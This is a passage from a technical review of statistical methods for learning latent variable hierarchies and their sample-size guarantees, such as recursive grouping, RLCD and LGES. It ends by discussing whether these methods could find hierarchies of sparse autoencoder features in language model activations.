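Very strong edges cause a different problem. In these experiments, Choi and colleagues contracted every edge between a latent variable and another node if their correlation was above 0.9, assuming the two were the same. That could explain why Chow-Liu recursive grouping recovered no clusters in Huang and colleagues' tree simulations, where typical edges have correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. An edge with a correlation of 0.99 has a length of only 0.01, and the theoretical sample size grows as 1/ρmin².

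### Tests that can decline to answer

*Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure* (Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2011) uses measured variables at every level instead of calculating distances to latent variables. Its algorithm, spectral recursive grouping, tests four variables at a time. If X1 and X4 are on one side of an edge and X10 and X13 are on the other, the product of the correlations within those two pairs is larger than the product for either of the other pairings. In the running example, the product is 0.0039 for the first pairing and 0.00098 for each of the others.

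The test subtracts a margin of error from both correlations in the larger product and adds it to both in the smaller one. If the first product is still larger, the test returns the pairing. Otherwise, it returns no answer. It never returns a wrong pairing as long as the true correlations lie within their margins. With a 95% margin for each correlation, the test would need 15,700 observations to identify this upper pairing about half the time, compared with about 440 for X1 and X2 against X4 and X5.

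The algorithm uses the test results only to rule out merges. Among the remaining pairs, it merges the one whose measured descendants are most strongly correlated. Weak evidence therefore leaves a merge possible, as low power does in a rank test, but the algorithm makes the best-supported merges first.

Anandkumar and colleagues prove that this recovers the tree with high probability from a sample whose leading term, for single variables with variance 1, is proportional to

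log(m/η) / [(γmin²/γmax) × (1 − c)]²,

where m is the number of measured variables, η is the allowed probability of error, γmax is the largest correlation between measured variables and c is the largest between latent ones. To find γmin, remove a latent variable, choose one measured variable from each of three remaining branches so that the weakest correlation among them is as strong as possible, and take the lowest value this gives anywhere in the tree.

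This measure depends on how far each latent variable is from the nearest measured ones, not on the longest route. In a hidden Markov model, every latent variable has a measured child, so γmin stays the same as the chain grows. In a full tree, γmin shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Because γmin enters the formula to the fourth power, two more edges with correlation 0.5 can multiply the bound by 256.

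The constants make the result unsuitable for planning a study. If the measured variables took only the values −1 and 1, with the correlations of the running example, the theorem would require about 1.5 billion observations to give a 95% chance of recovering the correct tree.

### When deep ancestors can be inferred

With each layer up the hierarchy, surrogates are further from the latent variables they stand in for, but more of them are available. Whether the top of a deep tree can be recovered from a modest sample depends on which effect is stronger. Biologists face this question when they reconstruct evolutionary trees. Living species are the measured variables, their extinct ancestors are the latent variables, and each position in the DNA sequences is an observation.

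Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch, in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, study a model in which each position has one of two states and changes along an edge with probability p, so the correlation along the edge is θ = 1 − 2p. After k layers of a binary tree, the root has 2^k descendants, each with correlation θ^k to it. Each descendant's information about the root is roughly proportional to the squared correlation, θ^(2k), so together they carry about (2θ²)^k. This total stays useful at any depth if 2θ² is above 1 and shrinks toward zero with depth if 2θ² is below 1. The threshold is at a θ of about 0.71, or a p of about 15%.

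On the favourable side of the threshold, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the required sequence length grows only with the logarithm of the number of species, assuming that all edge lengths are multiples of some small constant. On the unfavourable side, Mossel (2004) shows that balanced trees need a sequence length that grows as a power of the number of species.

The algorithm behind the positive result estimates the ancestral sequences. It takes a majority vote over a few layers of descendants, treats the result as the ancestor's state and repeats the vote further up the tree. Above the threshold, if each vote covers enough layers, there is an error rate q below one half such that whenever every state going into the vote is wrong with probability at most q, so is the result. The error therefore stays bounded however many times the algorithm repeats the vote. A single vote among all living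 species does not have this property when edges differ in strength, because some parts of the tree should then count for more than others.

With b children per node, the condition becomes bθ² > 1. In the running example each lower latent variable has three children and θ is 0.5, so bθ² is 0.75. Extending this pattern upward would produce a tree on the wrong side of the threshold. For Gaussian variables it is easy to calculate how quickly the information fades. Let s be the squared correlation between a latent variable and its best estimate from the measured variables below it, and t the same quantity for each of its children, with t = 1 if the children are measured. Then

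s/(1 − s) = bθ²t / (1 − θ²t).

With three children per node, the correlations √s are as follows.

| Layers above the measured variables | Edge correlation 0.5 | Edge correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

At an edge correlation of 0.7, the estimates hardly deteriorate after the first few layers, so a decision near the top needs only a little more data than one lower down. At 0.5, s eventually falls by a quarter with each layer. A test that compares the estimates for two latent variables then needs about 1.8 times as much data with each additional layer. A test that uses one measured surrogate for each latent variable needs about 16 times as much, because it ignores the information in most of the descendants.

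The weights in these estimates depend on the edge strengths, which the analyst also has to estimate. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2011), in *Robust estimation of latent tree graphical models*, introduce an estimator of hidden states that tolerates inaccurate parameters. They prove that on the favourable side of the threshold, the required sample size grows at most as the squared logarithm of the size of the tree. Their result covers Gaussian trees and many discrete ones.

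### Hierarchies that are not trees

All of these bounds require a single route between any two variables. If X and Y share two uncorrelated latent parents and all four edges have coefficients of 0.6, their correlation is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Their information distance is then 0.33, shorter than any single edge. If one coefficient is −0.6 instead, the correlation is zero and the distance is infinite. Distances no longer add along routes, so neither recursive grouping nor its error analysis applies.

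The rank procedure of Huang and colleagues applies to such hierarchies, but its theorem gives no sample size. We can derive a crude one by assuming that every nonzero canonical correlation is at least some δ > 0. The procedure tests only covariances between measured variables. With m jointly Gaussian measured variables and N samples, the error in every canonical correlation between any two groups of these variables is at most a constant times √(m/N) with high probability. If the procedure treats a canonical correlation as zero when its estimate is below δ/2, a sample size proportional to m/δ² is therefore enough to make all its rank decisions correct at once. The number of layers does not appear separately in this sample size, so depth matters only through its effect on δ.

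This bound is also pessimistic. When δ = 1/31, as for the upper decision in the running example, the constants in the argument give a required sample size of more than 4 million observations. The analyst must also know δ to set the cutoff, and near-cancellations between routes can make δ tiny even in a shallow hierarchy.

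## Choices that limit the damage

Even with a fixed sample, an analyst can choose a search that makes fewer decisions or bases each one on more data. Further checks can expose some of the remaining mistakes. These measures do not replace a calibration check, because a miscalibrated test introduces errors into every search that relies on it.

### Dividing the variables first

RLCD, the 2023 algorithm that allows measured variables to influence one another, begins by dividing those variables into groups. Like the PC algorithm, it deletes edges between variables that are uncorrelated given some of their neighbours. It then looks for cliques, sets of three or more variables in which every pair still has an edge, and joins cliques that share at least two variables. Dong and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, latent variables can only lie behind variables within one of these groups.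 The algorithm can therefore search each group separately, together with its neighbours.

Smaller groups mean far fewer tests. Forty measured variables form 780 pairs, but four separate groups of ten form only 180. A false merge in one group also has little effect on the others.

In a pure hierarchy like the running example, though, this phase doesn't help. Any two of the 18 measured variables stay correlated whatever other measured variables the test conditions on, so if the tests are correct, all 153 edges remain and the variables form a single group. Dong and colleagues show that when no measured variable influences another, RLCD gives the same result as the procedure of Huang and colleagues in the limit of infinite data.

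With finite data, the first phase can even do harm by deleting real edges that the later phases need. Measured variables on different branches have a correlation of 0.03125, and with 2,000 observations a 5% test fails to detect it 71% of the time. The first pass alone would delete about 58 of the 81 edges between the branches, so the cluster search could receive groups with variables missing. Dong and colleagues found that the first phase tends to delete too many edges, so they use a fairly high significance level there, which keeps more of them, and a level of 0.5% when searching for latent variables.

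The simulations compare RLCD with the older procedure on graphs in which measured variables can influence one another. The table gives the average F1 score for the skeleton (the graph without arrow directions), including latent variables.

| Graph | Method | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | RLCD | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Trees | Older procedure | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
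| Measurement models | RLCD | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Measurement models | Older procedure | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| General graphs | RLCD | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| General graphs | Older procedure | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The structural Hamming distance, which counts missing and extra edges, differs less between the two methods on general graphs. With 10,000 observations, it averages 21.4 for RLCD and 26.0 for the older procedure. On trees, the averages are 0.7 and 9.0.

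These results come from three random seeds and coefficients of up to 10 in absolute value. The researchers also chose the best of four significance levels for each method, which a user who doesn't know the true graph cannot do. RLCD took about three hours to finish the experiments, compared with one hour for the older procedure.

### Sampling error or a wrong assumption

RLCD's scores rise with the sample size, while the older procedure's scores barely change. The older procedure assumes that no measured variable influences another, which is false in these graphs. In one example with 10,000 observations, it added redundant latent variables to account for the edges it could not represent. More data reduces sampling error but not the error caused by a false assumption, so whether a score rises with the sample size helps distinguish the two.

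This comparison needs a wide range of sample sizes. In the running example, the chance of a false deficiency in the upper decision barely falls between 200 and 500 observations, so an analyst who compared only those two sizes might blame the model for errors caused by noise. A score that falls as the sample grows, as LaHiCaSl's did on a graph that violated its assumptions, is a clearer sign that the model is at fault.

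With real data, the true graph is unknown, so the analyst can check the search by running it on a random quarter of the observations, then on half, then on all of them, and counting the latent variables and edges each time. Some growth in these counts is normal because larger samples reveal weaker edges. To estimate how much, the analyst can simulate data from the graph found in the full sample and repeat the search at the same three sample sizes. If the counts grow much faster with the real data than with the simulated data, the model is probably missing something.

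### Scoring whole graphs

A score-based search compares whole graphs by how well they fit the data. LGES (Latent variable Greedy Equivalence Search), from a 2025 paper by Dong and colleagues, starts with half as many latent variables as measured ones, with edges from every latent variable to every measured variable and between all pairs of latent variables. It tries deleting a set of edges, refits the model, and keeps the deletion if the likelihood barely changes. The first phase works out which measured variables belong to which latent ones, and the second removes edges between latent variables.

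With N observations, LGES accepts a deletion that lowers the average log-likelihood by up to 0.25 log(N)/N. This is half of what the Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty for complexity, allows for removing one parameter. LGES uses the same tolerance however many parameters a deletion removes, so the tolerance doesn't correspond to any fixed error rate.

Dong and colleagues argue that such a search propagates fewer errors because one likelihood comparison can check several constraints at once. A rank-based search checks them one at a time, and each result affects later tests. They also argue that the usual p-value approximations are poor in small samples. This second argument is less persuasive because a likelihood threshold without a stated error rate does not solve that problem.

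The running example shows how much a joint comparison can gain. Suppose the analyst compares two candidate graphs, the true one and one in which all six lower latent variables have the same parent. The comparison uses only the sum of the three children in each cluster.

1. The sums for two clusters have a correlation of 0.125 if the clusters are on the same branch and 0.0625 otherwise.
2. With standardized sums and suitably scaled weights, the contrast between the branches has variance 1.0625, and each of the four independent contrasts within branches has variance 0.875.
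3. The best-fitting graph with one parent gives all five contrasts their average variance, 0.9125.
4. Twice the average difference in log-likelihood per observation is 5 log 0.9125 − log 1.0625 − 4 log 0.875 ≈ 0.0157.

The true graph has only one extra parameter, the correlation between R1 and R2, so a likelihood ratio test has one degree of freedom. The test needs about 7.85/0.0157 = 500 observations for 80% power. The next table compares this test with other ways to detect that the six variables do not share one parent.

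| Test at the 5% level | Observations for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Rank test on two pairs | 7,540 |
| Rank test of the children of L1 and L4 against the other 12 variables | almost 3,800 |
| Overall fit of the one-parent graph, without a rival | 2,900 |
| One-parent graph against two-parent graph | 500 |

The last comparison uses all 18 variables to test two graphs against each other, and its sample size applies only when the analyst has fixed both graphs in advance. A search that picks the best of many graphs has more chances to fit noise, so it needs stronger evidence.

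### How LGES performs and where it applies

Dong and colleagues tested LGES on 20 random graphs with an average of 15 measured and five latent variables. The table gives F1 scores for the skeletons recovered by LGES, RLCD and the tetrad method FOFC.

| Method | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGES | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| RLCD | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
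| FOFC | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

LGES does much better than RLCD with 100 observations and slightly better with 1,000. FOFC relies on separate tests, as RLCD does, but it nearly matches LGES with 100 observations. Their structural Hamming distances, which here also count wrong directions, are 20.8 for FOFC and 20.9 for LGES. So not every method that uses tests does as poorly as RLCD at that sample size. FOFC improves little with more data, probably because it looks for single latent parents and these graphs also contain groups of latent variables that share children.

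LGES held up well when the data departed mildly from its assumptions. With 1,000 observations and uniform noise, it scored 0.79. In another experiment, multiplying negative values by 0.8 made the relationships slightly nonlinear. LGES scored 0.71 there, and the next best method scored 0.65.

The theorem behind LGES excludes deep hierarchies because it requires every group of k latent variables that share children to have at least 2k measured children of its own. In the running example, R1 and R2 have none. LGES could find the six lower latent variables, but its first phase discards any latent variable without measured children. Even with unlimited data, it would then draw edges between all 15 pairs of lower latent variables, because no subset of them separates the others. An analyst could use LGES for the bottom layer and compare a few hierarchies above it by likelihood.

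### A score search is still a sequence

Hiremath and colleagues argue that score-based methods also propagate errors. A greedy search changes one part of a graph at a time, and the effect of each change on the score depends on the edges already in place. If an early step gives a variable the wrong parents, the search scores every later change to that variable against a faulty starting point. Hiremath and colleagues also cite work by Chickering that treats score comparisons as implicit tests of conditional independence.

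The argument applies to LGES in particular, because both of its phases only delete edges. The proof that it reaches the right graph assumes that the current graph always contains every true edge. One wrong deletion breaks this assumption, and no later step can restore the edge. LGES also merges overlapping groups of measured variables, so it can turn a single false pair into a large false cluster. The rank procedure can do the same, but it at least has a phase that tries to split false clusters.

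Dong and colleagues compared LGES with a search by Ng and colleagues that scores every permitted graph and so cannot suffer from an early mistake. With seven measured variables, the exact search had an F1 score of 0.89 and LGES had 0.88, so most of the error on these small graphs must come from the data and not from the order of the search. A long sequence of deletions could do more harm on larger graphs, but the comparison is hard to repeat there because the exact search is so slow. With eight measured variables, it already took more than 100 hours, while LGES took 17 seconds.

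A 2026 variant of RLCD combines the two approaches by using a score search in its first phase. For latent trees, starting from a Chow-Liu tree serves a similar purpose because it keeps each later search short.

### Adjusting all the edges together

Prashant and colleagues avoid a sequence of yes-or-no decisions by training a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data like its training data. Its decoder contains a table of possible edges between neighbouring layers of latent variables. Each edge has an adjustable probability during training, so gradient descent can change all the edges along with the functions that connect the variables.

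The training objective rewards a good fit and penalizes extra edges, dependence between noise terms, and latent variables with fewer than two pure children. Training can remove all of a latent variable's edges, so it also determines how many latent variables remain. It does not fix the lower layers before learning the upper ones, which removes the usual route by which errors spread upward.

On small simulated graphs with nonlinear relationships, the method averaged F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.97. The rank procedure of Huang and colleagues scored between 0.65 and 0.76, but it assumes linear relationships, so the gap doesn't show that continuous optimization is better at searching. The method also failed occasionally, which is hard to see from the averages. In one tree setting, the structural Hamming distance had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.49. If these figures cover six runs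 (two graphs with three trials each), five runs were perfect and one had a distance of 4.

Gradient descent can reach different graphs from different random starting points, and a graph that fits well may not be the best one. An analyst who uses this approach should train the network several times and report where the graphs disagree. Estimating sampling error requires resampling, because agreement between runs on the same data does not measure it.

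The method also requires all the measured descendants of a latent variable to be the same number of steps below it. In the running example, X1 is two steps below R1 and X10 is three, so the theory does not cover this tree. Prashant and colleagues applied the method to images of handwritten digits and found 62 latent variables. This shows that it can handle large problems, but there is no true graph to compare with the result.

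### Error signals and contradictions

Ideally, an algorithm would stop when its assumptions fail instead of returning a plausible graph. Li and Liu (2025), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations*, prove such a property for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. They assume that every latent variable has at least two pure children and three neighbours in total. Their algorithm recovers the whole graph in the limit if this assumption holds and raises an error signal otherwise.

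The algorithm first finds latent variables from the bottom up. As in a three-variable GIN test, it combines two active variables so that the result is uncorrelated with a third. It then tests whether the result is independent of every active variable outside the pair. In the running example, combining X1 and X2 so that the result is uncorrelated with X4 gives X1 − X2. This cancels the influence of L1, so the difference is independent of the other 16 variables. Combining X1 and X4 so that the result is uncorrelated with X7 gives X1 − X4, which still contains the noise of L1 and so depends on X2. The algorithm therefore identifies X1 and X2 as a pair, but not X1 and X4. Further tests determine whether one member of a pair is the parent of the other or both have the same parent.

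When the algorithm finds no more latent variables, it works out the remaining edges from the top down. If a latent variable has too few pure children, the upward stage either misses a latent variable or attaches false pure children to one. Li and Liu prove that this hidden mistake triggers the error signal in the downward stage.

The proof covers a false assumption about the graph but not wrong test results. In a finite sample, noise could trigger the warning when the assumption holds, and tests with little power could fail to trigger it when the assumption is false. A warning is therefore a good reason not to publish the graph, but with a few hundred observations, the absence of one is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

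RLCD's output can contain similar warnings. In an example from Dong and colleagues that violates one of their conditions, the final graph falls into three unconnected parts, although the edges from the first phase connect all the variables. This contradiction reveals the mistake, but not every violation produces one. When latent variables have too few children and neighbours to be identified, RLCD can report only edges between measured variables, and those edges are consistent with all the ranks.

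Noise can also cause contradictory rank decisions that would create a cycle, in which a variable indirectly causes itself. RLCD's code checks for cycles before it accepts a cluster. Analysts should record how often the check blocks a cluster, since each case means that at least one earlier decision was wrong or the model does not fit.

### Error rates for a whole graph

A significance level controls the error rate of one test, but readers usually want to know how likely the whole graph is to contain a mistake. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) presents a method that limits the probability of making any false discovery in a graph. The method needs an experiment on every measured variable, such as a separate perturbation of each gene. The paper applies it to gene expression in lung cancer cells.

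These experiments remove the need for a long chain of tests. For d measured variables, the method runs at most 2.5d² tests in two stages, and the tests within a stage do not depend on each other. With 18 variables that is at most 810 tests, and Hou and colleagues prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than 153. The second stage still relies on the first, so the guarantee requires large samples and enough power in the first stage. The method produces a graph of the measured variables, which can indicate that hidden causes are present but does not arrange them in a hierarchy.

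Without experiments, an analyst can still build a confidence set of hierarchies from a list of candidates. The analyst tests whether the covariances each candidate implies fit the data, and keeps every candidate with a p-value above 0.05. If the true hierarchy is on the list, a well-calibrated test keeps it in about 95% of samples. The number of candidates does not affect this rate, because only the true hierarchy's own test can exclude it.

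Such a set may be too large to settle the question. In the running example with 2,000 observations, it would contain the one-parent graph in about 44% of samples. The 95% rate does not apply if the list of candidates leaves out the true graph. An empty set, however, shows that none of the candidates fits.

### Resampling the data

Repeating the search on random subsets of the data shows which results depend on a few observations. Latent variables have no names to match across runs, so the simplest summary is the share of runs in which each pair of measured variables falls in the same cluster. For the next layer up, the analyst can record how often two clusters share a parent.

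The ordinary bootstrap, which draws N observations with replacement, makes rank tests reject true deficiencies too often. The original sample already contains noise that makes a deficient matrix look full-rank, and resampling adds about as much noise again, which roughly doubles the test statistic. For a true pair tested against 16 other variables, a 5% test would reject in about 64% of bootstrap samples, so real clusters would look unstable. A random half of the data drawn without replacement behaves like a smaller independent sample, so the test still rejects a true deficiency about 5% of the time on average.

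A merge can appear in both halves of the data and still be wrong. In the running example, the rank test on two pairs wrongly accepts a shared parent for L1 and L4 about 70% of the time with 2,000 observations, and about 82% of the time in halves of 1,000. An analyst who relied on agreement between halves could therefore become confident in a merge caused by low power. Instability is good evidence of uncertainty, but a stable merge deserves trust only if the test could have detected separate parents.

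Hiremath and colleagues suggest two further checks for graphs proposed by experts, and both could apply to recovered hierarchies. One tests whether a graph fits better than random graphs with a similar number of edges. This is a weak test, because a graph with the right bottom clusters would probably pass even if all its upper layers were wrong.

The other check is to repeat the analysis on overlapping sets of variables and compare the results for the variables they share. Disagreements are hard to interpret when clusters are small. If the analyst removes X3, L1 has only three neighbours left, one fewer than the rank theorem requires. A disagreement could then come from the missing variable rather than an error in the original graph.

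### Fit on held-out data

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), one of the most common fit indices for latent variable models, measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower values are better. Dong and colleagues used it to compare graphs from LGES with models from earlier psychological research. On 25 questions from a personality survey, the LGES graph had an RMSEA of 0.054, compared with 0.072 for the earlier model. LGES also did better on data about teacher burnout and multitasking.

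LGES had chosen its graphs using these data, while the psychologists had proposed theirs on other grounds, so some advantage for LGES was to be expected. This advantage matters most for the multitasking data, which cover only 202 people.

A low RMSEA is also weak evidence that the upper layers are correct. In the running example, putting all six lower latent variables under one parent gives an RMSEA of only 0.011 with unlimited data. Even merging L1 and L2 gives only 0.033. Researchers conventionally regard values below 0.05 as a close fit, so both wrong graphs would be accepted. The values are low because RMSEA averages one local mistake over 129 degrees of freedom, most of which are unrelated to that mistake.

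Comparing rival graphs on held-out data is more informative. The analyst searches for graphs and estimates their coefficients on one half of the data, then calculates the log-likelihood of each observation in the other half under each graph. The average difference in log-likelihood between two graphs, divided by its standard error, shows whether one graph's advantage is larger than chance would explain. Calculating the standard error from the observed differences also allows for heavy tails, provided the observations are independent.

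With 2,000 observations in the running example, the two-parent graph would have an expected advantage of about 7 log-likelihood units on the held-out half, with a standard deviation of about 4, so it would score higher than the one-parent graph in roughly 97% of samples. At the same sample size, the rank procedure accepts more than half of the false pairs that lead to a single parent. One could therefore use the rank search to find the lower clusters and the likelihood comparison to choose between a few arrangements above them.

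An analyst cannot use held-out fit to choose between graphs that imply the same covariances. For example, reversing the arrow between R1 and R2 leaves the fit unchanged. The comparison also covers only the graphs the analyst thought to include.

### Reporting a recovered hierarchy

The following procedure gives readers enough information to judge each part of a graph separately.

1. State the sample size, the significance levels and the smallest canonical correlation that the tests could detect with 80% power. For two pairs of variables at the 5% level, this is about 2.8/√N. Include the results of the calibration check.
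2. Run the search at several significance levels and on at least 100 random halves of the data. For each cluster, and for each grouping of clusters, give the share of runs that contain it. Report the layers separately, because an average over the whole graph would hide weak upper layers behind strong lower ones.
3. List plausible rivals to each uncertain part, including graphs that split a large cluster or give its members separate parents. Compare them on data that the search did not use, and report the differences with their standard errors.
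4. Simulate data from the final graph with its estimated coefficients, then repeat the whole search. Do the same for the closest rivals, since simulating only from a graph with a false merge cannot show how often the search creates that merge.
5. Report every error signal, blocked cycle and contradiction between stages, along with any setting changed after seeing the results.
6. Draw only the structure that these checks support. If the data cannot separate two upper latent variables, show the alternatives side by side. Leave an edge undirected unless non-Gaussian data or an experiment determines its direction.

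## Whether these guarantees can guide the analysis of neural network activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in every layer. Networks seem to represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. The directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate them. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and it fires on a token when its weight is above zero.

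A dictionary is a flat list of features, but many concepts are nested. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corgis and greyhounds, which are both dogs, and describes how larger dictionaries tend to split one broad concept into many narrow features. A hierarchy would show which features belong together, so a researcher could examine or switch off a whole group. Rank tests might find such a hierarchy if the features are treated as measured variables and the broader concepts as latent ones.

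### When nested concepts give low rank

Suppose a broad concept is present on a share π of tokens, and feature i fires with probability b_i when the concept is present and never otherwise. If sibling features fire independently given the concept, the covariance of features i and j is b_i b_j π(1 − π). The covariance matrix between two pairs of siblings therefore has rank 1. The noise terms here are not independent, but the rank result still applies because it requires only that they be uncorrelated.

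For a rare concept, the correlation between the concept and feature i is about √b_i. So a feature that fires on a quarter of the concept's tokens has an edge correlation of about 0.5, as in the running example.

Some siblings exclude one another, as dog breeds mostly do. If at most one can fire at a time, the covariance between two siblings is −π² b_i b_j. The rank is still 1, but no linear model with a single latent parent can produce three negative covariances among three children, because the product of the three covariances would have to be positive. If the broad concept also has its own feature, that feature does not account for all the dependence between its children, so RLCD could add a latent variable that does not exist.

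A causal reading also assumes that concepts generate the features, and *Complete or Sparse* (2026) finds that representations behave differently depending on whether labels cause latent variables or the reverse.

### The width of a dictionary

A modest dictionary of 4,096 features has 8,386,560 pairs. If the features form 1,024 true clusters of four, only 6,144 of these pairs lie within a cluster. Even with 99.9% power on each of the remaining pairs, the first round would produce about 8,400 false deficiencies. If these were spread evenly over the dictionary, merging overlapping pairs would almost certainly join all 1,024 clusters into one. Large false groups start to form at about 512 false pairs, or 99.994% power.

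The test of one pair against the other 4,094 features has 4,093 degrees of freedom. The table shows how many independent Gaussian observations the test needs at the 5% level if every pair from different clusters has a second canonical correlation of 0.05.

| Power for each pair | Expected false pairs | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 million | 94,000 |
| 99.9% | 8,400 | 183,000 |
| 99.9999994% | 0.05 | 293,000 |

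Near-perfect power takes only about three times as much data as 80% power, so width alone does not rule out the method. The size of the correlation matters more. If the smallest second correlation were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the sample size in the last row would rise to about 29 million.

The first round also takes little computation, because a single inversion of Σ, the covariance matrix of all the features, is enough for all 8.4 million tests. For any pair, inverting the matching 2 by 2 block of Σ⁻¹ gives the covariance left after predicting the pair from all the other features. Comparing this with the pair's own covariance matrix gives both canonical correlations.

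The main computational obstacle is testing larger groups. At a million tests a second, the 11.4 billion groups of three would take about three hours, and the roughly 11.7 trillion groups of four would take about four and a half months. Prashant and colleagues cite the poor scaling of discrete searches as a reason for their continuous method.

### Many tokens, fewer observations

Muchane and colleagues collected a billion activation vectors from one layer of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google language model, using the first 256 tokens of Wikipedia articles. These tokens are far from independent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activations. Individual features also depend on earlier tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that feature activations from earlier tokens help to reconstruct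 later ones.

If two tokens from the same article have a correlation of 0.2 on both canonical variables, the clustered-sample formula reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 11, so a billion tokens count as about 90 million independent ones. Taking one token from each article is safer and still leaves about 4 million observations. The tokens should come from the same position in each article, because Lubana and colleagues found that the dimension of the activations and their correlations change with position, and a mixture of different rank-1 matrices usually has higher rank.

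Sparse firing is a bigger problem for the standard test. When a broad concept is absent, all of its features are zero. For two pairs of siblings, this inflates the test statistic by a factor of 1/π, where π is the fraction of tokens on which the concept is present. If that fraction is 1%, a test at the 5% level rejects the true cluster about 84% of the time, however large the sample. A Wald test that estimates fourth moments can correct this, but only if the features fire together often enough. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 2,000 fire together about once in 4 million tokens.

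The SAE itself also creates dependence. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulates activations in which the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. If an encoder read two independent concepts of equal variance by projecting onto directions this close, its readings would correlate at 0.29. An SAE's threshold removes part of this interference, but the rest violates the assumption of independent noise.

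The measured variables may change from one training run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that retraining the common TopK SAE on the same distribution is not guaranteed to produce nearly the same dictionary and feature values. A hierarchy over one dictionary could therefore reflect the SAE's training run as much as the network.

### Why more data can remove every latent variable

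Rank theorems assume that a true cluster has exactly low rank. In real activations, small direct influences, interference between features and nonlinear relationships will almost always raise the rank slightly. Suppose four features share a latent parent, all with edge correlations of 0.5, and the test splits them into two pairs. If something else adds 0.01 to the correlation between one feature from each pair, the second canonical correlation between the pairs is 0.0066 instead of zero. With 180,000 observations, a test at the 5% level then rejects the cluster 80% of the time.

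With 4 million independent observations, the test of a pair against 4,094 others can detect a second correlation of 0.008. The search will then reject most real clusters at rank 1, and reject them again at higher ranks. It may finish without finding any latent variables, although a smaller sample from the same network would have produced some. The 1/N rule for choosing the significance level does not prevent this, because power still rises with sample size.

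### Testing for approximate rank

A researcher can instead use an equivalence test to check whether the excess correlation is small enough to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the (r + 1)-th canonical correlation is at least some tolerance, and the test accepts rank r only if the data clearly show that the correlation is smaller.

This reverses the roles of the two errors. The significance level now limits how often the test accepts a matrix whose excess exceeds the tolerance, so a Bonferroni correction reduces false findings of deficiency instead of increasing them. With Gaussian data and a tolerance of 0.02, about 1.6 million independent observations would be enough to test all 8.4 million pairs with at most a 5% chance of making even one false acceptance and an 80% chance of accepting any given pair that is exactly deficient. Sparse features would require more observations.

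The theorems for exact rank are still useful if there is a clear gap between small and large canonical correlations. Suppose every nonzero canonical correlation in an ideal hierarchy is at least δ, and the whitened cross-covariance matrices of the real data differ from the ideal ones by at most ε, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. Each canonical correlation is then within ε of its ideal value. Correlations whose ideal value is zero are at most ε, and the others are at least δ − ε. If δ is greater than 2ε, a cutoff between ε and δ − ε therefore gives every matrix its ideal rank. The search uses only these ranks, so it returns the graph that the theorem guarantees for the ideal hierarchy.

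But the researcher does not know ε or δ, and the gap between them closes as the hierarchy gets deeper. For tests on two pairs with edge correlations of 0.5, each further layer makes δ at least four times smaller, while the departures from the model need not shrink. The upper decision in the running example has a correlation of 0.032, so it tolerates an ε of at most 0.016. If the gap is missing in the population, collecting more data will not restore it.

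Approximate rank also makes merging overlapping pairs less reliable. When the rank test uses a tolerance, each overlap can add a little error, so the ends of a long chain may have little in common. The stricter merging rule, which also tests every other pair in the cluster, is therefore safer here.

### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use rank tests to find a latent hierarchy in neural network activations. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* has similar aims. Its system, CausalBridge, infers names for unnamed variables from their place in a causal graph, and naming neural network features is one of its motivating uses. But the paper applies RLCD only to five questionnaires and lists network features among the settings not yet tested.

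The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) of Muchane and colleagues learns a hierarchy of features without rank tests. It has a top-level dictionary of broad features, each with its own small SAE for narrower ones. Each small SAE can be active only when its broad feature is, and it selects one narrow feature at a time. This design follows earlier findings about how language models represent categories. For example, the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus another for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

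On the Gemma activations, the H-SAE reconstructed the vectors better than a standard SAE, with either 16 or 64 narrow features under each broad one. But it can't show how many levels the network's concepts have, because its architecture fixes the number at two.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, let the tree change during training by moving inactive features to new parents. They first show why co-firing is not enough to define a parent. In one SAE, a feature for words about time was weakly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, though the two are unrelated in meaning. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens also appears to be the parent of many unrelated features.

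To remedy this, they require the directions of both parent and child to align with a direction that a separate classifier finds for the child's concept. This requirement rejects the false pairs they examined. The same problem could affect rank tests, which also use only statistical dependence. For example, features that all respond to a token's position might form a cluster that has rank exactly 1 but no shared meaning.

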